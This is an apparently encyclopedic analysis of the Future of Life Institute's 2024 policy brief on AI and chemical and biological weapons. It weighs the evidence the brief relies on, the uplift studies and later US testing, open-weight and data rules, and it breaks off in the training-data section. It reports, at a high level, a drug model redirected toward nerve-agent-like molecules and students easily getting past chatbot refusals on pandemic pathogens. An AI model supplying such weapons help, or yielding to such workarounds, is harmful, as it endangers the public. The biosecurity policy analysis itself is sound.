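# The Future of Life Institute's 2024 Paper on AI and Chemical and Biological Weapons

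## What the paper is and the policies it responded to

On 27 February 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, an eight-page policy brief for the US federal government. In it, Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein, who both worked on US policy at FLI, argue that AI makes chemical and biological weapons easier to design and obtain. They propose eight measures, six on these weapons and two on advanced AI in general. The paper contains no original experiments. Its 21 footnotes cite journal articles, think-tank reports, government documents and some news stories.

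FLI was founded in 2014 and is best known for its March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. It does both campaigning and analysis. Before the paper came out, FLI staff had commented on the federal government's AI risk framework and testified at the Senate's forums on AI.

The paper is one of three Future of Life Institute (FLI) briefs on what FLI calls "AI convergence". According to FLI's *AI Convergence* page, policy experts have usually studied dangerous technologies one at a time, while AI can amplify the risks of several at once. The first brief, on cybersecurity, appeared in 2023. Chaudhry and Klein's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2023) followed on 14 November of that year. It has the same structure as the 2024 paper: a definition of the field, a list of threats, six specific recommendations and a closing call for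 general regulation of AI. The nuclear brief closes by calling for a system of audits and licences for advanced civilian AI, so the two general measures in the 2024 paper look more like part of FLI's wider programme than conclusions drawn from chemistry or biology.

### Definitions and historical background

Chaudhry and Klein define a chemical weapon as a chemical that someone uses intentionally to kill or harm through its toxic properties. The definition also covers munitions and equipment designed for that purpose. Its wording closely follows *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, an explainer from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons.

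The treaty's definition is wider. It covers every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. The test is intent, so a chemical need not be on any list. One of the paper's main concerns is that AI can design toxic compounds missing from government watch-lists. Such a compound would already be illegal under the treaty once someone made it as a weapon, so the gap is in detecting it.

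The authors define biosecurity as everything done to prevent biological threats, reduce the risk from them, and prepare for, respond to and recover from outbreaks or attacks. The definition covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats. They do not define a biological weapon, which usually means a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from a living thing, that someone uses to do harm. Toxins also count as chemical weapons.

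Some of the paper's historical background is inaccurate. Chaudhry and Klein write that 200 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) listed 193 member states and one country, Israel, that had signed without ratifying. The convention still has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, though South Sudan attended the treaty's annual conference in November 2025 as an observer, according to OPCW's *Attendance and Participation by Non-Signatory States at the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

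The authors also attribute "millions of casualties in both world wars" to chemical weapons. The United Nations' figures are lower. *Chemical Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), puts deaths in the First World War at nearly 100,000 and casualties since that war at more than one million. Another UN page instead gives a million casualties for the First World War itself. In the Second World War, armies used chemical weapons in Asia but not on European battlefields, and the Nazis murdered people with poison gas in the camps. Counting those murders would bring the total into the millions, but the authors give no indication that they included them.

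None of this affects the argument about AI, but the paper's account of chemical weapons today matters a little more. Chaudhry and Klein describe chemical attacks of the last fifty years as small in scale and isolated, and note that the OPCW has declared the end of all official stockpiles. That July 2023 declaration covers only the stockpiles that member states had declared, not hidden ones or those of non-members. The fifty years also include Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and the attacks in Syria that UNODA lists, including the one at Ghouta in August 2013, none of which required AI.

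### The technical terms

A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose AI system trained on large amounts of text; chatbots run on LLMs. A biological design tool is a specialised AI system trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological material. Both store what they have learned as model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Once a developer has put the weights online, it cannot recall them.

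Synthetic DNA is DNA that a company or a laboratory machine builds to order from a written sequence. Synthesis turns a design on a computer into physical material, which is why many proposals involve synthesis screening, which means checking orders and the customers who place them before the supplier makes or ships anything.

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The paper's example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. The resulting knowledge may help scientists develop medical countermeasures, but it may also help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

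### US policy in February 2024

The main federal policy on AI at the time was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Chaudhry and Klein cite two parts of it. One is section 4.1, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI systems. The guidelines were to cover red-teaming, in which people try to make a system do harm, and auditing dangerous capabilities in areas such as biosecurity.

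Section 4.4 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, especially biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI could help someone develop such weapons, and the Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The White House science office also had 180 days to write a framework for screening synthetic DNA. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grant holders to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The office issued this 2024 framework in April, two months after FLI's paper.

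Chaudhry and Klein do not mention section 4.2, which matters for one of their general recommendations. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Department of Commerce on their training runs, how they protected the weights and the results of red-team tests. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. The White House had announced in January 2024 that it was using emergency production powers to compel such reports. Chaudhry and Klein therefore overstate the gap when they write that the federal government "lacks a mechanism for tracking" the development of advanced AI.

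Many safeguards were still voluntary. A developer above the threshold had to report test results, but no federal law required it to test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, or to withhold a model that did badly. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test for biological risks before release, but the promise was not binding. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to which the authors want to add tests for chemical weapons, was voluntary guidance. DNA suppliers could choose whether to screen orders. Developers were free to publish model weights, and the Department of Commerce had only just begun to collect public comments on whether that should change.

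President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months.

### Two threats and eight recommendations

Chaudhry and Klein sort the threats by the kind of AI involved. Their first category mostly covers specialised systems, which they say can identify known toxins quickly, discover new ones and help design more dangerous pathogens. Their main evidence is an experiment with drug-discovery software. Their second category covers LLMs, which they say give non-experts hazardous information and help them deceive suppliers and scientists. They rely most on a classroom exercise at MIT for this category, which also includes cyberattacks on laboratories, hospitals and water treatment plants.

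The six specific recommendations are:

1. Require tests of advanced general-purpose AI systems for their ability to help with chemical weapons, and set minimum audits before launch.
2. Restrict access to AI systems that could discover dangerous toxins, or that someone could modify to do so, and restrict the release of their weights.
3. Forbid companies to train LLMs on dangerous information, and create new classification levels to keep such information out of reach.
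4. Write AI into federal guidance on dual-use research of concern, and write biological and chemical risks into AI risk frameworks.
5. Oblige DNA suppliers, laboratories and others to verify who is buying and what they are buying (Know Your Customer, Know Your Order), to use standardised synthesis screening, and to make sure that they are corresponding with a human.
6. Invest in biodefence, including early warning, protective equipment, medical countermeasures and supply chains.

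The two general ones are:

1. Require developers to register large training runs and large purchases of computing power, and to know their customers.
2. Make developers strictly liable, meaning legally responsible whether or not they were careless, when their systems cause or facilitate harm.

The paper discusses chemical weapons first in its account of the problem, and its first two recommendations are about them. The measures it proposes outside the AI industry mostly address biological risks. The authors warn that LLMs could help someone deceive chemical manufacturers, but the screening they describe in detail is for DNA sequences.

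### How much of this was already on the table

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) had already set out several of these ideas. In it, Jonas Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, introduced the term "biological design tools" to separate their risks from those of LLMs. He argued that LLMs mainly spread existing capabilities to more people, while design tools mainly increase the maximum possible harm by letting skilled groups make something worse than they otherwise could. Together, the two might enable many more people to cause that greater harm.

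FLI's two categories divide AI systems in roughly the same way as Sandbrink's, but their claims differ. Chaudhry and Klein expect design tools to let smaller groups with fewer resources produce enhanced pathogens. Sandbrink thought that designing an optimised pathogen would still take significant skill, time and resources, even with AI, though he expected better AI lab assistants to lower that barrier. He also doubted that an AI assistant would help much with physical skills such as handling a pipette, but thought it might help more with undocumented tweaks to a procedure that an expert could explain if asked.

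He was also more guarded about the evidence, calling the risks "still largely speculative". He wanted careful studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with tools they already have, such as the internet. He pointed out that the MIT exercise had no comparison group of students searching the internet.

Sandbrink proposed four main measures, and versions of all four appear in FLI's list:

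| Sandbrink (2023) | FLI's paper (2024) |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluations before release, including of modified versions of a model | Required tests and minimum audits; tests of modified versions before any release of weights |
| Weigh the benefits of publishing weights against the risks | Restrict the release of weights for dangerous systems |
| Discuss whether powerful lab assistants and design tools need user authentication | "Know your customer" duties for AI developers |
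| Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | The same, plus a check that the customer is human |

FLI's versions are generally firmer. For instance, Sandbrink wanted developers and policymakers to collect evidence on open release, while Chaudhry and Klein want to restrict it. Their other recommendations, from limits on training data to strict liability, go beyond his.

They cite policy papers by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, but they do not cite Sandbrink. Many groups were making similar proposals at the same time, so a later policy's resemblance to one of the eight recommendations is not evidence that FLI's paper influenced it.

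### What FLI did next

In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy. The Future of Life Institute replied on 17 June with *Turning Vision into Action*, which turns several of the February recommendations into proposals for Congress. Systems that could pose CBRN threats would have to pass through a secure government test environment before deployment. Congress would ban training AI models on the most dangerous dual-use research and pay for protective equipment and medical countermeasures. Strict liability would apply to general-purpose systems trained with more than about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. *Turning Vision into Action* does not include synthesis screening among its recommendations on these weapons.

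FLI's wording was more careful in June than in February. In February, Chaudhry and Klein wrote that AI had already substantially lowered the expertise needed for chemical weapons, and that LLMs were lowering it for biological weapons. In June, FLI wrote that current models had "not yet significantly increased the abilities of malicious actors" to launch biological attacks, but warned that newer models were good at explaining the science and troubleshooting experiments. The two views are compatible, because access to information is not the same as the ability to carry out an attack.

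That September, FLI gave the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risk, as FAS announced in *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The project covered nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cybersecurity, largely the same topics as FLI's three briefs. More than 300 people attended its workshops. A report on biological risks came out in January 2026, and the project ended on 20 May 2026 with FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026).

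This last report is broader than the 2024 paper, and FAS is more openly unsure about where AI is going. It sets out three rival views of AI: that it is overhyped, that it is powerful but manageable, and that it may lead to systems beyond human control. It advises policymakers to ask what evidence would count against any proposal and whether that evidence would arrive in time to matter. Its recommendations include stronger testing, security for models, independent review of high-risk uses such as biological design, and limits on broad access to capabilities that favour attackers. Several are close to what Chaudhry and Klein asked for two years earlier. But FLI paid for the work and FAS thanks Chaudhry by name, so the agreement is not independent support, even if, as FAS states, the views are the authors' own.

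## The paper's case that AI makes these weapons easier to obtain

All eight recommendations depend on the claim that AI already makes chemical and biological weapons easier to obtain. The drug-software experiment and the MIT classroom exercise gave good reason for concern, but neither showed as much as Chaudhry and Klein suggest.

### Drug-discovery software

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them, normally rewarding predicted effect on a disease and penalising predicted toxicity. The organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on science and arms control, asked the company to talk about how someone might misuse such tools. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, told Chemistry World that the team realised within five minutes of discussing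 it that they could reward toxicity instead.

They did so, and steered the software towards molecules like a known nerve agent. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates that passed the team's threshold. These included the nerve agent itself and other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. Many others were new, and the model predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, stopped there, wondering whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They did not make or test any of the molecules, or look into whether anyone could make them.

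Chaudhry and Klein call the results "thousands of novel chemical weapons" and later, more accurately, "putatively toxic substances". The software produced a list of predictions, and Urbina told Chemistry World that some were bound to be false positives. Nobody knows how many of the molecules are toxic, or stable enough to exist.

The authors also write that most of the new compounds, "as well as their key precursors", were missing from government watch-lists. That is plausible for the compounds, because they were new. But the team never worked out how to make them, so it could not have known their precursors. It warned only that other software, which plans chemical syntheses, might make lists of controlled ingredients less useful.

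Chaudhry and Klein stress that the experiment needed only some programming, open data, a 2015 Mac and a few hours. Their list leaves out the commercial molecule generator and the toxicity models that the company had already built for its normal work, though similar software is freely available. Another paper, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, describes machine learning in chemistry as open to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge.

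### Would new poisons matter?

Some chemists doubt that the experiment changes much. Jeffrey Kovac of the University of Tennessee told Chemistry World that chemists have long designed new molecules, and that existing chemical weapons are so toxic that worse ones might make no real difference. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) add in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that an attacker could more easily make a traditional agent than develop a new one, though they still call the result a wake-up call. They work at the two Swiss institutions that organise the conference, and one of them, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the company's published account of the experiment.

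Another objection is that an attacker with a design would still have to make the substance, handle it without being poisoned and find a way to deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes what seemed possible in theory often failed in practice. She thought regulation was premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help to produce a weapon.

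The drug industry has a similar problem. In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) list a "synthesizability gap" among the hard limits of AI drug design, meaning that models still propose molecules that chemists cannot easily make. They also note that AI has not yet reduced the failure rate of drugs in clinical trials, but that is less relevant here because a drug, unlike a weapon, has to be safe as well as active.

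The people who take the experiment most seriously worry about how easily the team redirected an ordinary research tool. Elana Fertig, then at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so fast could speed up weapons development even if the later steps stayed hard. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at Cambridge, was more surprised by the field's shock than by the result. He told Chemistry World that drug designers should have thought of such a test themselves.

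Kovac also leaves out one of Chaudhry and Klein's better points, that a new poison can be useful to an attacker without being deadlier than the old ones, because doctors might have no treatment for it and defenders might not know what to look for. This matters more for a state or a well-equipped group than for an amateur, who would struggle to make any nerve agent. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI makes candidate poisons easier to find, but not Chaudhry and Klein's statement that AI has "substantially lowered" the expertise needed to develop chemical weapons.

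Automation could weaken the objection about synthesis. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, covers two kinds of automated laboratory. Cloud laboratories run experiments for remote customers, and self-driving laboratories also use AI to choose the next experiment. Combined with design software, such services could in principle let a customer design and make complex molecules without handling the ingredients. Inspectors who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the work.

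The advisers do not claim that this has happened. Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and according to one review they cite, the security concerns are manageable if operators act early. The advisers are also more careful than FLI about AI design tools, writing that these "could be misused" to reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals.

### Pathogens, proteins and genomes

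Chaudhry and Klein claim that design tools put enhanced pathogens within reach of smaller groups. They rely on a Nuclear Threat Initiative report for this claim and cite no experiment comparable to MegaSyn. The evidence that AI can design working biological material has become much stronger since the paper was published.

In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI models trained on DNA to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses in the laboratory. The models' developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The researchers were specialists with a well-equipped laboratory, so their result fits FLI's view less well than Sandbrink's, which is that design tools mainly extend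 what skilled groups can do.

General-purpose models have also begun to take part in this kind of work. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), by Kyle Swanson and colleagues, describes a team of LLM agents that designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. With high-level guidance from a human researcher, the agents chose and combined specialised design tools and produced 92 designs. In laboratory tests, two showed improved binding to recent variants. Binding to a target is far from enough to cause disease, and the researchers were looking for treatments. But an LLM that can run design tools makes the Future of Life Institute paper's distinction between LLMs and design tools less clear.

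The paper's most extreme claim is that AI can help attackers aim biological weapons at particular "genotypes, races, ethnicities, tribes, families, or individuals", and so make genocide easier, potentially on a global scale. Its only source for this is a commentary on the website of *National Review*, a political magazine. Ethnic groups would be difficult to target because most human genetic variation lies within populations, so few markers would separate one group cleanly from another. Chaudhry later said such weapons were still technically very challenging to make.

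### Chatbots and expert knowledge

In the second half of the argument, Chaudhry and Klein describe an attacker who uses an LLM to learn the science, write deceptive emails to suppliers, buy through illicit markets and hire temporary workers who each see only part of the job. They write that, "taken together", these abilities "enable the production and deployment of chemical weapons", but they give no source for this chain of steps. The two studies they cite on how people use LLMs for such purposes are both about biological attacks.

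The Future of Life Institute gives the most space to an MIT exercise that Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens, outlined how laboratories can produce viruses from synthetic DNA, and suggested where a person without the skills might get help. They offered most of this freely, and the groups easily got past the occasional refusal.

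Chaudhry and Klein repeat this list of results almost word for word but leave out the limitations that Soice and colleagues acknowledge. The exercise was qualitative, with no detailed records, and the account rests on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, and they could use search engines during the exercise. As Sandbrink noted, there was also no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added.

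No one tried to carry out the chatbots' advice, either. Soice and colleagues write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", mainly because little is publicly known about which viruses could cause one. They expected the danger to grow as scientists identified more of these viruses. The exercise does show that chatbots would discuss the subject with beginners. It also shows that the safeguards of 2023 were weak, as Chaudhry and Klein say.

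They add that "other experiments" had shown how people could exploit LLMs for hazardous information, but they cite only one, an interim report that the research organisation RAND published in 2023. RAND's final report came out in January 2024, a month before FLI's paper. In it, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest compared biological attack plans written by teams with an LLM and the internet with plans written by teams with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The study had so few teams that it could have missed a modest effect, and it tested 2023 models. It was still the best controlled comparison available to FLI, and it did not support FLI's case.

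Later that year, Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on both LLMs and biological design tools in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They found that the research was at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. They concluded that existing systems posed no immediate risk and that researchers needed better ways to study future ones.

### Answering questions and doing laboratory work

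Two larger studies from February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. Both compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them on computer-based problems, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a real laboratory.

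| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people from non-technical fields and 47 with technical backgrounds | 153 people, mostly undergraduates |
| Work | Eight sets of biology questions, coding and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours |
| Without LLMs | About 5% accuracy, after adjustment | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
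| With LLMs | Over 17% accuracy, after adjustment | 5.2% completed the core tasks |

Zhang and colleagues write that LLMs made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy, 1 to 19, by 4.16 gives about 1 to 4.6, or 18% accuracy, so accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is still a large gain. Novices with LLMs did better than those without on seven of the eight task sets. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many of the tests, the LLMs alone scored higher than novices using them.

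Zhang and colleagues also write in their summary that 89.6% of participants with LLMs "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. The results section makes the weaker claim that these participants' written comments showed no sign of difficulty. The safeguards can hardly have been much of an obstacle, though, given how far the scores rose.

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the two groups. The tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a stock list. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks, against four of the 77 who also had LLMs. The companies' safety filters were off, so filtering cannot explain this result.

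The difference between the studies has more to do with the tasks than with the models, since both mainly used models from the first half of 2025. An LLM can often answer an on-screen question directly, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, ask about it in a useful way and recognise a bad reply. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and materials, and beginners were badly placed to spot the mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

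The trial could also have missed a real benefit by chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of participants to finish without LLMs and 40% with them. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But a benefit as large as the one on computer tasks would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 23%, which is above the roughly 17% at the top of the trial's 95% confidence interval. So LLMs probably helped less with the core laboratory work than with computer tasks, at least for these beginners.

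The LLMs may still have helped, even though the trial found no significant difference. The group with LLMs did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them, a gap just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone who got further with an LLM might also finish the work if they had more than eight weeks.

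In the cell-growing task, more than half of the novices who had the internet but no AI learned to keep cells alive, many more than the researchers had expected. This weakens a sceptical argument that experts often make, that laboratory skills protect society because people can learn them only from other people. For that task, at least, the barrier was lower than experts had assumed.

These results mean that FLI's claims about access to information should be assessed separately from its claims about the ability to use it. Chaudhry and Klein argue that people used to need a doctorate or a job at a leading laboratory to get dangerous expertise, and that LLMs remove that requirement. Zhang and colleagues' results strongly support the part of this argument about written knowledge. Hong and colleagues found much less change in what beginners could do with that knowledge. Their trial also left out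 acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so it did not test the claim that LLMs help attackers deceive suppliers. Neither study covered chemical weapons.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because beginners will get better at using LLMs and newer tools make fewer errors in biology or can connect to automated equipment.

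Chaudhry's own assessment had already become more cautious. In a background paper for a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology, held by FLI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Chaudhry described the help that LLMs give would-be attackers as marginal but changing. The paper appears in FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

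## The measures aimed at AI developers

Five of the eight recommendations would put duties on companies that build AI systems. Chaudhry and Klein give each a single paragraph that states an aim but leaves most of the design open. FLI's June 2024 proposals to Congress filled some of the gaps. Since then, developers, state governments and federal agencies have tried several of these measures, usually in weaker forms than FLI wanted.

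### Required evaluations

Chaudhry and Klein want the government to require tests of whether an advanced general-purpose system could help someone obtain the information and procedures for developing chemical weapons. The tests could also cover the system's ability to deceive people, reach illicit markets or arrange illegal payments. Systems would have to meet minimum auditing requirements before launch.

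The heading and the required test mention only chemical weapons, although the stated purpose is to guard against biological weapons too. Biden's order had already asked for guidelines on biosecurity tests, so chemical weapons may have seemed to be the remaining gap, but the paper does not explain the choice. It also does not specify which systems need testing, who would test them, or what would happen if a system did badly.

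In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute proposed requiring an independent audit and a licence for any AI system that crossed one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 training operations, 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or a set score on a capability test. The auditors would work for the government or be accredited by it, and they could prohibit a release. The developer would have to prove that its system was fit to launch.

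Some developers already apply their own thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, including filters that check conversations as they happen and tighter security for the weights. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. By September 2026, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic was treating that newer model as having reached its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy allows a model that reaches this threshold to be released, but requires stronger protections.

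Responding to a bad test result with safeguards on a narrow subject partly addresses the worry that required tests mostly measure knowledge. A rule that blocked every model with a high score on written questions would have blocked the models that gave the novices in Hong and colleagues' study no measurable help with the core laboratory work. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to narrow safeguards. But Anthropic sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and can rewrite them, which is the kind of self-governance that FLI wanted to end for the riskiest systems.

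Federal testing is voluntary. The main tester is a centre at NIST that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name, which follows the Trump administration's switch from "artificial" to "super" intelligence. The centre's remit includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, so a federal body can now run the test that Chaudhry and Klein wanted. By May 2026 the centre had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so the testers can measure what a model can do as well as how often it refuses.

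President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a separate scheme. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The classified tests used for this decision measure only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very good at chemistry without qualifying. The order bars using the scheme to create any mandatory licence.

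Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the scheme works. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised the details in August without publishing them. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), they were still secret in mid-October. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Liu proposes federally funded research centres as assessors because they take no money from the developers.

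The binding rules come from the states, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
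| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, and register with the state |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws cover chemical weapons. New York's definition of a catastrophic risk includes expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). But neither law prescribes a test or a passing mark. California requires each large developer to describe its own thresholds and then, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, to comply with what it has published. This makes voluntary promises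 enforceable, but what a developer must comply with still depends on how much it promises.

SB 53 is deliberately less strict than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California State Assembly describes SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach". John Bailey defends this approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar law in Illinois. He argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency is therefore the right place to start.

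Two proposals in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, announced in July in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), would require independent audits of the largest developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says licensed outside bodies would judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. A Senate draft is closer to FLI's June position because it would let the government block models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing over who should run the tests.

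Both proposals would at least partly override state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* lists this among its objections to the House bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the current session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Limits on releasing model weights

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it can no longer filter requests, close accounts or fix flaws it discovers later. Chaudhry and Klein cite a study that found others can cheaply remove a model's safety training.

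The paper calls for restrictions on both the use and the weights of any system, specialised or general, that testers show could discover dangerous toxins. The restrictions would also cover future versions and "similar systems". Before releasing weights, a developer would have to confirm that the model lacks such abilities and that nobody could add them by further training. No test can confirm this, because testers can only report that they tried and failed with a certain amount of time and money. Read literally, the rule would therefore stop the release of almost any capable model. The Future of Life Institute made a more workable proposal in June, which combined secure testing in proportion to the risk with a legal duty to take all reasonable measures against retraining for illegal purposes.

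Such limits would reduce the benefits of open weights, which let researchers examine a model directly, hospitals and laboratories use one without sending their data to a company, and small firms build products without paying for access. The Commerce Department weighed these benefits after a public consultation that was under way when FLI's paper appeared. Its telecommunications agency concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models and encouraged them in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). An export rule of January 2025 would have restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The department announced that May that it would rescind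 the rule.

The harder problem for an American rule is that the strongest downloadable models come from China. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A rule that bound only American developers would therefore leave stronger models online than those it removed.

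Those figures come from general benchmarks, and the gap may be different in biology or chemistry. If it is similar, downloadable models are now reaching roughly the level at which Anthropic decided in September that Opus 5.5 needed protections against weapons misuse. The US government can test foreign models, but by the time it does, the weights are already public. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026.

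This makes the recommendation look weak for LLMs unless China joins in. It is more useful for specialised biological tools, since many of the leading ones come from American universities and companies, though other countries could build their own.

### Keeping hazardous information out of training data

Developers can limit what a model learns even if they cannot control it after its release. Chaudhry and Klein would forbid companies from training LLMs on hazardous information. Soice and colleagues made a similar proposal in their 2023 paper on the MIT exercise. They suggested that security experts identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death, so that developers could exclude these and related web pages from training data.

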